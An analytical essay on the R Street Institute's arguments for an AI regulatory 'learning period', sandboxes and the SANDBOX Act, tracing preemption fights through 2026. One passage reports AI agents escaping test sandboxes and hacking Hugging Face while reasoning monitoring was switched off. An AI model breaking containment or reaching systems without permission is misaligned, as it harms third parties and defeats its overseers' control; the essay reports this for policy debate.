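# The R Street Institute's case for AI regulatory sandboxes and a "learning period"

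## R Street's case against AI rules set in advance

The R Street Institute is a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C., and a prominent opponent of laws written specifically for artificial intelligence. Its senior fellow Adam Thierer argues that governments should enforce existing laws, wait for actual harm before writing new ones, and let companies experiment in the meantime. Three policy tools support this approach. A "learning period" would bar certain new AI rules for a fixed time. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product under supervision while the state relaxes some existing rules. A safe harbor protects a firm from a given penalty if it has met stated conditions. In its 2025 impact report, the R Street Institute says its own scholars originated the idea of an AI moratorium and testified on it before Congress four times that year.

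Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market group, founded R Street in 2012. R Street says on its *About R Street* page that it accepts no government funding, and it links there to its annual tax filings. ProPublica's *R Street Institute* page, which compiles those filings, lists 2024 revenue of $15.1 million, 99.2 percent of it from contributions. R Street's page names no donors, but some funders disclose their grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* grant page lists $1.25 million over two years for general operations, awarded in March 2024. The Packard Foundation's *R Street Institute* page lists $600,000 over three years for work on governance, and a further $25,000 in 2026. These sources don't establish whether AI companies are among the donors. That is a fair question, since R Street's proposals would lower those companies' costs, but the merits of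 its arguments don't depend on the answer.

Thierer has worked on technology policy since the early days of the commercial internet, and he takes his main evidence from that period. According to the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* with him, he started at the Adam Smith Institute in 1991 and later worked at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, all of them friendly to free markets.

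### Two defaults and three tools

Ex ante regulation means rules that a company must follow before or while it offers a product, whether or not the product has hurt anyone. Licensing requirements and mandatory audits are examples. Ex post enforcement comes after a harm or a violation, through lawsuits, fines, recalls or prosecution.

The two kinds of rule rest on different defaults. Under what Thierer calls permissionless innovation, anyone may launch a new technology without prior approval. Under the precautionary principle, the state restricts a risky technology until someone shows that it is safe enough. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) likens the choice to a criminal trial in which new products are either innocent until proven guilty or guilty until proven innocent. The contrast is less sharp in practice. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance that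 criticises Thierer's position, Winter and Bullock (2026) note that the European Union endorses a version of the precautionary principle in which regulators do not presume guilt, but weigh the costs of acting against the costs of not acting.

Soft law is the third ingredient. It covers standards, codes of conduct and best practices that guide companies without binding them. Thierer counts regulatory sandboxes as soft law too, which is a slightly awkward fit, since a sandbox changes how binding rules apply to a particular firm. (The word has a second meaning in computing, where a sandbox is a sealed environment that isolates a program. That sense returns below.)

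The three tools would affect the same company differently. Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot that coaches people through anxiety, in a state that reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A sandbox could waive the licensing rule for a year, for a limited number of users, in return for regular reports to the regulator. A learning period would leave the licensing rule in place but stop the state from passing a new law on AI chatbots. A safe harbor would neither waive the rule nor block new laws, but it would spare the firm a fine if it had followed an agreed protocol for users in crisis. The learning period is the most disputed of the three, partly because it is the only one that requires nothing from the firm in return.

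### The argument of the 2023 studies

Thierer built the case in two policy studies, published in March and April 2023. The second, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023), starts from what scholars call the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. Formal rulemaking takes months and often years, so a rule may be out of date before an agency finishes it. Thierer argues that AI makes this worse because it has no clear boundary and is used in almost every industry. He adds that Congress is too divided to pass much, and that developers can move to another country if one clamps down.

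Rules written before a product is in use must rest on guesses about what will go wrong, which Thierer calls "regulation by hypothesis". He objects that officials who plan around the worst case tend to ignore opportunity cost, the value of the products that never appear. His example is driverless cars. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, said it was considering requiring its approval before any highly automated vehicle could go on sale. The agency cited aircraft certification as a model and admitted that the process typically takes three to five years. Certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and some 200,000 hours of staff time. Thierer argues that a delay of that length would have led to more deaths, since human drivers kill people every day. The Department of Transportation dropped the idea and issued voluntary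 guidance instead.

That argument is good where the new product replaces something dangerous. But its strength depends on the product being safer than what it replaces, and in 2016 nobody, including Thierer's side, could know that for certain.

Thierer also objects to the cost of compliance, which falls hardest on small firms. He cites the European Commission's estimate that the quality management system required by the EU's AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain. The five-year total, between $550,000 and $690,000, would be trivial for Google but might put a company of six people out of business. As a warning, he points to reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which began as documents of a few pages. They now average more than 600 pages and take four and a half years, and opponents of a project can use them to stall it.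 He also cites federal licensing policy in the 1950s, which helped keep DuMont, a would-be national television network, from getting established. American viewers then waited some thirty years for Fox. In the R Street interview, he says that some AI companies now want regulation to protect them from competitors.

Lawmakers can answer the point about small firms by exempting them. Many recent bills cover only "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. But an exemption needs a threshold, and thresholds become outdated. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The example weakens Thierer's claim that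 AI rules must crush small firms, but it supports his claim that rules become outdated. Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency update the definition of a frontier model.

The last premise matters most, because if governments hold back, something else must deal with the harms. Thierer lists many existing safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Injured people can sue for negligence or for a defective product. Civil rights statutes already forbid discrimination in hiring, housing and credit, whatever tool the employer or lender uses. Several agencies can order recalls, and in February 2023 NHTSA required Tesla to update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles. Soft law supplements these powers. The main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute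 of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding and reducing risks.

The Tesla recall is a favorable example for relying on existing law, because Congress regulated the auto industry long before cars had much software. NHTSA already had the powers and engineers it needed to act quickly. Soft law has a different limit. Regulators can treat a broken public promise as deception, but they have little to enforce against a company that promises little. Thierer does not claim that these tools cover everything. He argues for using them first, and allows that some ex ante rules "may eventually become more necessary" and that Congress could adjust existing statutes if new problems persist.

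### The internet as proof

Thierer cites American internet policy in the 1990s as evidence that the approach works. The Clinton administration opened the internet to commercial use. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barely mentioned the internet and so kept it out of the licensing system that governed telephones and broadcasting. In its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, the White House said that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid unnecessary new rules. By 2021 the digital economy accounted for $2.41 trillion of value added, or 10.3 percent of American GDP. Thierer says that Europe chose heavier rules and that it is hard to name a leading global information technology company based there.

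The comparison shows that an enormous industry can grow around a new technology without a special regulator. Thierer's critics Winter and Bullock accept something like this, writing that the hands-off policy has held up better than Congress's 1992 attempt to plan ahead for home taping, which personal computers soon made obsolete. But the comparison cannot show how much of the growth came from the policy, since Europe and the United States differed in much besides their rules.

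Section 230 of the 1996 Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, is more awkward for Thierer's argument. He calls it the linchpin of the growth that followed, but it was a new rule, written for a new technology, that blocked lawsuits. The internet therefore flourished under light regulation in advance and unusual protection from lawsuits afterwards, not under ordinary ex post enforcement. For AI, Thierer relies on courts to catch what regulators miss, and the 1990s are a poor test of whether courts can do that.

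The argument is also weak on harms. Thierer concedes that the internet brought privacy and security problems nobody foresaw, and that people are still working on them a quarter of a century later. But he argues that early mandates would not have solved these problems without stunting the technology. That may be right about the internet, where most damage was gradual and society had time to respond, but people dispute whether AI's harms will be as gradual.

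### Existing law at work: the suits against OpenAI

Lawsuits against OpenAI are an example of ex post enforcement. Private plaintiffs have sued the company over harm they link to its chatbot, ChatGPT, including suicides. They allege that OpenAI released the chatbot to the public without adequate safeguards, and they rely mainly on product liability and negligence law.

Thierer predicted something close to this in 2023, when he listed product liability and negligence among the remedies for AI harms and expected lawsuits over algorithmic harm to multiply. Both bodies of law long predate chatbots, and plaintiffs did not need a statutory definition of artificial intelligence to sue. Thierer also named state attorneys general, who can act under consumer protection law when a company deceives the public about its product.

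The plaintiffs went to court after the alleged injuries, and no judgment can undo a death. Supporters of ex post enforcement answer that the threat of a large judgment makes every developer more careful beforehand. They may well be right, but the threat deters companies only to the extent that they expect to lose. Thierer worries that there will be too many lawsuits. He writes that common-law liability will certainly apply to AI, and that the real question is whether it will be too heavy a burden in such a litigious country.

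### Harms that cannot wait

Waiting for harm makes sense only if people can repair the harm afterwards, or at least survive it and learn from it, a point Winter and Bullock press. They agree with Thierer more than most of his critics do. They reject strict precaution, doubt that governments can predict technology, and don't want heavy regulation now. They also start from the same pacing problem, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that a slow government has to start early.

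They argue that if there is a real chance of AI changing society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, some public control will come. Such a technology would have military uses, and no government would leave it wholly unregulated, any more than it would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. A government needs years to hire experts, set up secure testing and draft workable powers, so if it waits until the danger is obvious, it will act too late, or panic and act badly. They suspect that people who are content to wait do not really believe that AI will become so powerful.

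In the meantime, they want fairly modest measures, including reports to government on the most advanced models, published safety policies, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and public money for testing. They say that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They leave it to others to defend their opening assumption about timing, and a reader who rejects that assumption can also reject much of the urgency.

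In the R Street Institute interview, Thierer accepts a stronger case for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". But the harm must meet all five conditions, so an irreversible disaster fails the test if it is uncertain or still five years off. By the time a danger is both highly probable and immediate, the years that Winter and Bullock want for preparation have passed.

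In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from sealed test environments, which are also called sandboxes, and reached outside computers without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mark Dalton responded for R Street that October in *Containment Failure*, which treats the escapes as ordinary security failures. OpenAI had run the test with its safeguards switched off. By the company's own analysis, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT would have made a breakout more than a hundred times less likely. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitoring was not running. Dalton concludes that laboratories need better engineering and more security professionals, not more government oversight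 bodies.

The diagnosis is persuasive within its limits, but it also supports the usual argument for requiring precautions. A leading company had effective precautions available and did not use them, and a third party was harmed. Dalton looks to the market for the remedy, pointing to firms that have begun to sell containment tools.

R Street's other reply is to a much broader proposal, a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It provides for an open-ended pause on AI development, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and prison terms of up to 20 years. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman object that the bill would give the state unprecedented power over technology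 and speech, weaken competition, and stifle an investment boom that one projection puts at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032.

Those are serious objections to a ban, but Winter and Bullock do not propose one, and they also regard a treaty against frontier AI development as bad policy. Their disagreement with R Street is narrower. It is about how much government should know and be able to do before anything goes wrong. Thierer once moved some way towards their position on this. In his April 2023 study, he proposed that NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, form a standing working group on AI to bring companies and critics together as problems arose. The group would have had no power to make companies give it information.

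## The learning period, a temporary ban on new AI rules

Thierer argues that legislatures should wait, but nothing requires them to. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which the R Street Institute published in May 2024, he therefore proposed that Congress temporarily forbid certain new federal and state AI rules. At the time, Colorado had just enacted the first broad state law on AI, California was advancing SB 1047, and Thierer counted more than 700 AI proposals in Congress and the state legislatures.

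### What the pause would block

Thierer's moratorium would stop governments from creating a general AI regulator or new licensing schemes. It would also block "open-ended algorithmic liability" and override state and local rules that interfere with a national market. He did not define open-ended liability. The term might cover only new statutes that let people sue over algorithms, or it might also cover court rulings that extend ordinary negligence law to chatbots. The broader reading would limit the courts he relies on to deal with harm after the fact. He also did not say how long the moratorium would last.

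Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection, the environment, intellectual property and national security would stay in force, and governments could "fill gaps as necessary". States would keep authority over some of their traditional fields, including education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer admitted that preemption, where federal law overrides state law, would be hard to draft for a technology that affects almost everything. If a national framework proved impossible, he wanted states to agree on similar light rules, perhaps through compacts. Meanwhile, the 439 federal agencies he counted would review whether their rules already covered AI or overregulated it, and identify where AI could improve public services.

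Thierer claimed the pause would have two benefits. It would give new products room to grow, especially those of small firms and of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. It would also give policymakers time to find out which problems deserve regulation, by "testing predictions and policies" first. The second benefit would make this a learning period and not just a ban, but Thierer left it mostly undeveloped. Agencies would study their own rulebooks, but nobody would have to collect evidence of harm or report by a certain date, and he named no finding that would end the pause early.

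### Two earlier pauses

Thierer's precedents are a 1998 law on internet taxes and a 2004 law on private spaceflight. The Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or "multiple and discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce, such as a higher tax on an online sale than on the same sale in a shop. States that already taxed access could continue to do so. The first extension ran out in November 2003, and Congress did not pass the next until December 2004, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* and the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), an annotated text of the statute. By then some states had begun taxing DSL, an early form of broadband. The Congressional Research Service counts eight temporary extensions before Congress made the ban permanent in 2016.

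This pause did come with a body whose job was to learn, the 19-member Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce, which Congress appointed and gave a deadline. The commission could make a formal recommendation only if two-thirds of its members agreed (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000). They reached that threshold on the digital divide, privacy and international tariffs, but a plan for taxing electronic commerce won only a simple majority. Thierer, then at the Heritage Foundation, complained in *After the Net Tax Commission* (2000) of a year of "seemingly endless political grandstanding". The tax ban may well have been good policy, but it did poorly as a way of learning, since the commission failed to agree on its main question and the ban outlived it by decades.

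The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 is a closer precedent for an AI learning period in one respect, because it restricted safety rules rather than taxes. It stopped federal regulators from setting most rules to protect people on board private spacecraft, unless a design or practice had caused a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Regulators could still set rules to protect people on the ground. The restriction was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, and it now runs to 2028. Regulators had little to learn from for much of that time, because no private American craft took people to space between 2004 and 2018.

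So one temporary pause became permanent and the other will have lasted about 24 years. Both were also much narrower than a pause on AI rules. Omer Tene, a technology lawyer quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, said that federal moratoriums are rare and usually cover very specific technologies. Space passengers also sign a form acknowledging the risk, whereas people rejected by a hiring algorithm have signed no such form and may not know that an algorithm was involved.

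### From a general pause to a ban on state rules

By the following spring, the moratorium had become Thierer's second choice. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group that Congress should ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively. But he doubted that lawmakers could agree on the contents of a federal framework, so he proposed the moratorium instead. It would still have limited new federal rules as well as state ones. At a minimum, he wanted it to stop states from regulating the capabilities of frontier models, and he urged Congress to cover "AI discrimination" laws like Colorado's too.

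The House of Representatives took up only the half of the learning period proposal that restrained the states. The provision was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget package that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Under the provision, no state or city could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years. Congress and federal agencies could still make AI rules.

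Thierer had proposed a pause on new rules, but the House provision barred enforcement, so it also suspended AI laws that states had already passed. A 2019 Illinois law, for example, requires employers to tell job applicants when AI will evaluate their video interviews and to get their consent. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) judged that the House text would likely void that law.

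### Three state laws under the House text

What survived depended on a list of exceptions, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints in full. Leaving aside provisions that carry criminal penalties, which were exempt, the text set three conditions:

- The law's primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permits.
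- The law places no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, paperwork or civil liability, unless federal law imposes it or a general law applies it equally to non-AI systems with "comparable functions".
- The law charges no fee unless the fee is reasonable and treats AI like other systems.

Colorado's AI act fails the test on almost any reading. It requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and carry out impact assessments. These duties apply specifically to AI and are not meant to speed up its adoption.

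R Street's position depends on general consumer protection laws continuing to apply, so it matters whether the provision would preserve them. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a guide to the provision, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, held that a ban on deceptive practices would survive under the second condition as long as it treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. IAPP read the drafters' apparent intention the same way in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*.

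But the text joined its three conditions with "and". Brody (2025) pointed out in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that a law therefore had to meet all three, which a fraud statute could not do because its main purpose is not to help deploy AI. Read literally, the exception protected almost nothing. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argued that the phrase "comparable functions" was also a problem because AI usually replaces a person, so a court may have no comparable non-AI system to look at.

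Frazier and Thierer's partial answer was that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace ordinary state powers. I think a court would probably have tried hard to avoid Brody's result, but companies facing a fraud suit would certainly have tried the argument. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025), warned that states could not count on the courts.

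Utah's 2024 AI act requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, and makes them liable for consumer violations that involve it. Haykel thought the ban would likely block those parts. The same act set up the state's sandbox, the kind of experiment R Street supports. The sandbox easily meets the first condition, because it relaxes rules to get products into use. But participants must accept terms, such as reporting to the state, that apply to them because they offer AI. If a court counted those terms as a requirement on AI, the sandbox would fail the second condition, and it must meet both. Utah could reply that a voluntary agreement does not regulate anyone. Frazier and Thierer themselves called the status of voluntary programmes unclear.

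Changing every "and" to "or" would have caused the opposite problem, Brody noted, because any law without a special fee would have qualified for an exception. In late June the office of Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, put an "or" between the two exception clauses in the Senate's version. Brody (2025), in *The AI Moratorium Could Gut State Tax Revenues*, accepted that this appeared to exempt general laws. It would presumably have exempted Utah's sandbox too, but Colorado's act still would not have qualified.

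### The defeat in the Senate

Cruz's committee had already changed the provision to fit the Senate's rules. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule excludes measures whose effect on the budget is only incidental. The committee therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, so a state that wanted the funds would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. In the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer said this probably made the measure "more palatable under the Byrd rule". He also wanted a federal framework to follow.

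Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was a leading opponent. Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a shorter, five-year pause, with exemptions for state laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's likeness. In return, she dropped her plan to strip the moratorium from the bill, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025).

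The exemptions covered a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) argued that this left the public worse off. In the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, Thierer disagreed and predicted that states would abuse the exemptions by presenting AI rules as general laws. The critics had the stronger argument about the wording. A child-safety law about chatbots puts its whole burden on AI, so the exemption might not have applied in one of the cases Blackburn cared about most.

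The deal collapsed almost at once. The Tech Oversight Project's *The Senate's Stunning Rebuke of the AI Moratorium* recounts how Blackburn joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters of a pause voted for the amendment once they had lost.

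### How large is the patchwork?

Much of the case for overriding the states rests on the number of bills. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in little more than four months. Most bills fail, however. Their February 2026 paper for the R Street Institute, *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, counted over 1,200 proposals in 2025, of which more than 180, or about 15 percent, passed. Thierer has not always distinguished bills from laws. When he defended the Blackburn-Cruz deal, he wrote of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up".

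Many of the state AI laws that pass impose few duties on a typical AI company. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites a count of 107 state AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research programmes. Only Colorado imposed extensive duties on developers. Few of these laws would have affected a start-up selling accounting software nationwide. Still, if the two tallies are comparable, the number of new laws rose by about two-thirds in a year, and by the end of 2025 both California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. The patchwork is growing, but the bill counts make it look several times larger than it is.

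### Who would run the experiments?

A harder objection is that a congressional ban on state rules would itself prevent learning, because one state could no longer try a rule while the others watch. Supporters of state regulation call the states "laboratories of democracy" for this reason. *A dangerous plan to win the AI race is circulating*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the example of federal legislation on non-consensual intimate imagery, which followed similar laws in dozens of states. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an older case, in which California limited car emissions in the early 1960s and the industry asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered doing the same.

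R Street has two replies. Frazier and Thierer say that states could still experiment with laws that don't single out AI. Thierer (2025) also argued in his *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that states stop working as laboratories when one or two large ones in effect set the rules for everyone. That is a strong point about frontier models, because a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state. New York's governor also boasted that her state's law set the "national standard".

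This point is much weaker for laws about how people use AI. An employer can follow Illinois hiring rules in Illinois without changing how it hires in Texas, yet the House text would have blocked these laws too. Congress also doesn't have to act before a state passes an outlier law. President Obama signed a law overriding Vermont's labeling requirement for genetically modified food less than a month after the requirement took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think an outlier justifies preemption only if its rule is flawed and likely to spread, and in September 2025 they saw no sign that Colorado's rule was spreading.

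### Preemption without protection

Forty state attorneys general objected that the House provision would eliminate state safeguards without putting a federal scheme in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress does not usually override state laws without replacing them. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there. A moratorium with no federal rules might therefore have failed in court.

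Frazier and Thierer answer that existing law would still protect people, and that when Congress overrode state rules for the internet in the 1990s, it did not replace them with a new tax or regulatory regime. The tax ban supports their argument, but some of their other examples, such as airlines and medicines, do not, because the federal government regulates the safety of both through large agencies with powers to inspect and approve. In saying that existing law would still protect people, they also overlook statutes like the Illinois interview rule, which was itself an existing protection.

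Thierer's September testimony partly addressed this objection. He still regarded a moratorium as an option, but he proposed a narrower plan in which Congress would preempt state rules on frontier models and state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general laws and regulate its use in policing, schools and elections. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would oversee frontier safety, and Congress could give it more money and authority. Thierer also allowed for "light-touch" federal rules, including transparency requirements and tailored liability. In 2024 he had wanted to restrain the federal government too, but he was now prepared to accept some federal regulation if it replaced the states' rules.

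### The fight over preemption in 2026

On December 11, 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a national framework and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so lasting preemption still required Congress to act.

The bills that followed split R Street's allies. Blackburn circulated a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Thierer attacked its "countless new mandates" and open-ended liability, in remarks quoted in the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft much closer to Thierer's testimony. According to Insurance Journal (2026), it would bar states from regulating the development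 of AI models, including by requiring tests before release, but would let them regulate how people use AI. Technology firms praised the draft, while consumer groups objected to it.

That same month, press reports suggested that the White House might offer technology firms some preemption if they backed three online safety bills. The Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty to protect minors from harms such as anxiety, the App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify users' ages, and the NO FAKES Act deals with AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills*, Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected the trade. They expected "Swiss cheese" preemption that left existing state rules standing while Congress added unconstitutional limits on speech. A year earlier, Thierer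 had accepted exemptions for child safety and likeness laws to get a pause. The two positions are consistent because an exemption leaves state law in place, while these bills would create new federal duties.

In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that Congress should not let the dispute over preemption block federal legislation that the country needed anyway.

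Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. The next day, in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that the new Congress would prefer investigations and subpoenas to a comprehensive AI law. He expected the states to keep legislating about chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to begin legislating about robots.

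## The SANDBOX Act and waivers from existing federal rules

On September 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Senate rejected the pause on state laws, Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. President Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended a sandbox that July. The act was the only bill Cruz introduced with his framework for AI legislation, which he set out in a hearing statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the framework's five pillars, Congress should promote innovation and growth, partly through faster permits for AI infrastructure; protect free speech, especially from foreign censorship; prevent a patchwork of state rules; stop harmful uses such as AI scams aimed at older people; and defend "human value and dignity".

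### What a company could ask for

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would place the programme in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies could ask OSTP to have almost any federal rule waived or modified, including guidance, bulletins and frequently asked questions. The programme would not cover Acts of Congress or state laws. A product would only need to contain some AI, and a company could also seek a waiver for a "business model or production method" that uses AI in part.

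Suppose a company sells an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it as a medical device. The company wants to retrain the model every month, but an FDA regulation requires it to notify the agency again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company therefore asks OSTP to waive that regulation. It could not have used a waiver to avoid the original clearance, because the statute itself requires companies to notify the FDA before first selling such a device.

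A company of any size qualifies if it is under federal jurisdiction and has a business in the United States, or plans to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It must name each rule it wants waived and explain why. It must also describe the foreseeable risks, say how it would reduce them, and argue that the benefits outweigh them. Benefits to consumers, jobs, economic opportunity or AI innovation count, but so does greater efficiency in the company's own business.

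### The decision, and what happens if an agency is late

OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the FDA, which then has 90 days to decide and may ask for 30 more. The FDA must consult industry and technical experts and weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. If the app also needed a waiver from another agency, each agency would decide whether to waive its own rules, and OSTP could approve the application in part.

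To refuse a waiver, the FDA must explain how it could cause harm, how likely that harm is, and why a narrower waiver would not solve the problem. If the FDA recommends changes, the company has 60 days to make them, and the FDA then has up to 60 more days to review the request again.

If the FDA misses its deadline, the OSTP director must presume that it does not object and may go ahead. *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes this as automatic approval, which is slightly too strong because the director "may" proceed but doesn't have to. The bigger problem is that the bill relies on the FDA's decision for a list of risks. The company's agreement must contain terms to reduce those risks, and the company must warn consumers about them. If the FDA never submits a decision, there is no list, and the bill doesn't require OSTP to write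 one, though it should.

If the FDA refuses, the company can appeal to the OSTP director, who has 60 days to decide whether the company has answered the FDA's concerns. If the director thinks it has, the waiver is approved despite the FDA's refusal. The company must sign an agreement with both the director and the head of the FDA before the waiver takes effect. The bill has no procedure for an agency head who refuses to sign, which might give a reluctant agency a second chance to block the waiver or just lead to a lawsuit.

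If the FDA agreed on the first attempt and everyone used the full time allowed, the company would have its terms about five months after applying.

### Up to ten years under a waiver

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for up to ten years in all. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and cannot fix the breach. The FDA has no vote on renewal.

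Before launch, the company must post a notice on a public website. The notice must identify the company, say that it is taking part in the programme, and warn that the app is temporary and may not work as intended. It must also say that the company can still be sued and tell consumers where to complain. The bill does not require a warning inside the app, so a patient who never visits the website could miss the notice.

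The company has 72 hours to report any incident that harms a consumer, counted from when the incident occurs rather than when the company learns of it. If the app wrongly reassures someone about a melanoma, the company may not find out for a year. It must also send OSTP reports on the number of users, any unexpected risks and any harm. These are due shortly after the start, around the midpoint and before the end of the first two years.

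The FDA cannot fine the company or suspend its license for breaking the waived rule as long as the company keeps to its agreement. Patients keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to ask a court for an order against the company. The bill does not mention punitive damages, or the fixed sums that some consumer statutes award without proof of loss. A patient's lawyer may also lose a useful argument, because a company with a waiver can say it broke no rule.

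Only the director can revoke a waiver, and only for a breach of the agreement, after giving the company at least 30 days to correct it. Harm to patients is not in itself a ground for revocation. The FDA would keep its powers under every law and rule that the waiver did not cover, and it could insist on a stop clause in the agreement, though it is odd to leave an emergency stop to negotiation.

Each year, OSTP would send Congress a report on the waivers it had granted, including their benefits and harms, and a list of rules that Congress should amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then use a fast-track procedure, under which a House committee would have ten legislative days to act and the House would debate the repeal for two hours. Senators could not debate whether to take up the repeal, but the bill sets no limit on debating the repeal itself,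 so a filibuster might still be possible. The programme would end 12 years after OSTP established it, but any repeal would be permanent.

### Are old rules the problem?

R Street welcomed the bill within days in *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, which argues that the AI debate has mostly been about new rules, while old ones may already block useful products in healthcare, transport and finance. R Street argues that agencies rarely revisit those rules, citing a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. Waivers would let lawmakers see how a change works before they adopt it. R Street calls this "entrepreneurial administration," a phrase it borrows from Phil Weiser, who later became Colorado's attorney general.

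Deloitte counted edits to text by running software over 217,714 sections of the 2017 Code of Federal Regulations, according to Provalis Research's *Text Analytics in Practice*. *Reducing regulatory burden on business* (Kohli 2017) gives a nearly identical figure from Deloitte, with 67 percent of sections never edited since their creation. But a section can be a single definition that needs no editing. The count also misses repeals, the most thorough kind of revision, because repealed rules are no longer in the code. And agencies often change how a rule works by issuing guidance, without editing the rule's text.

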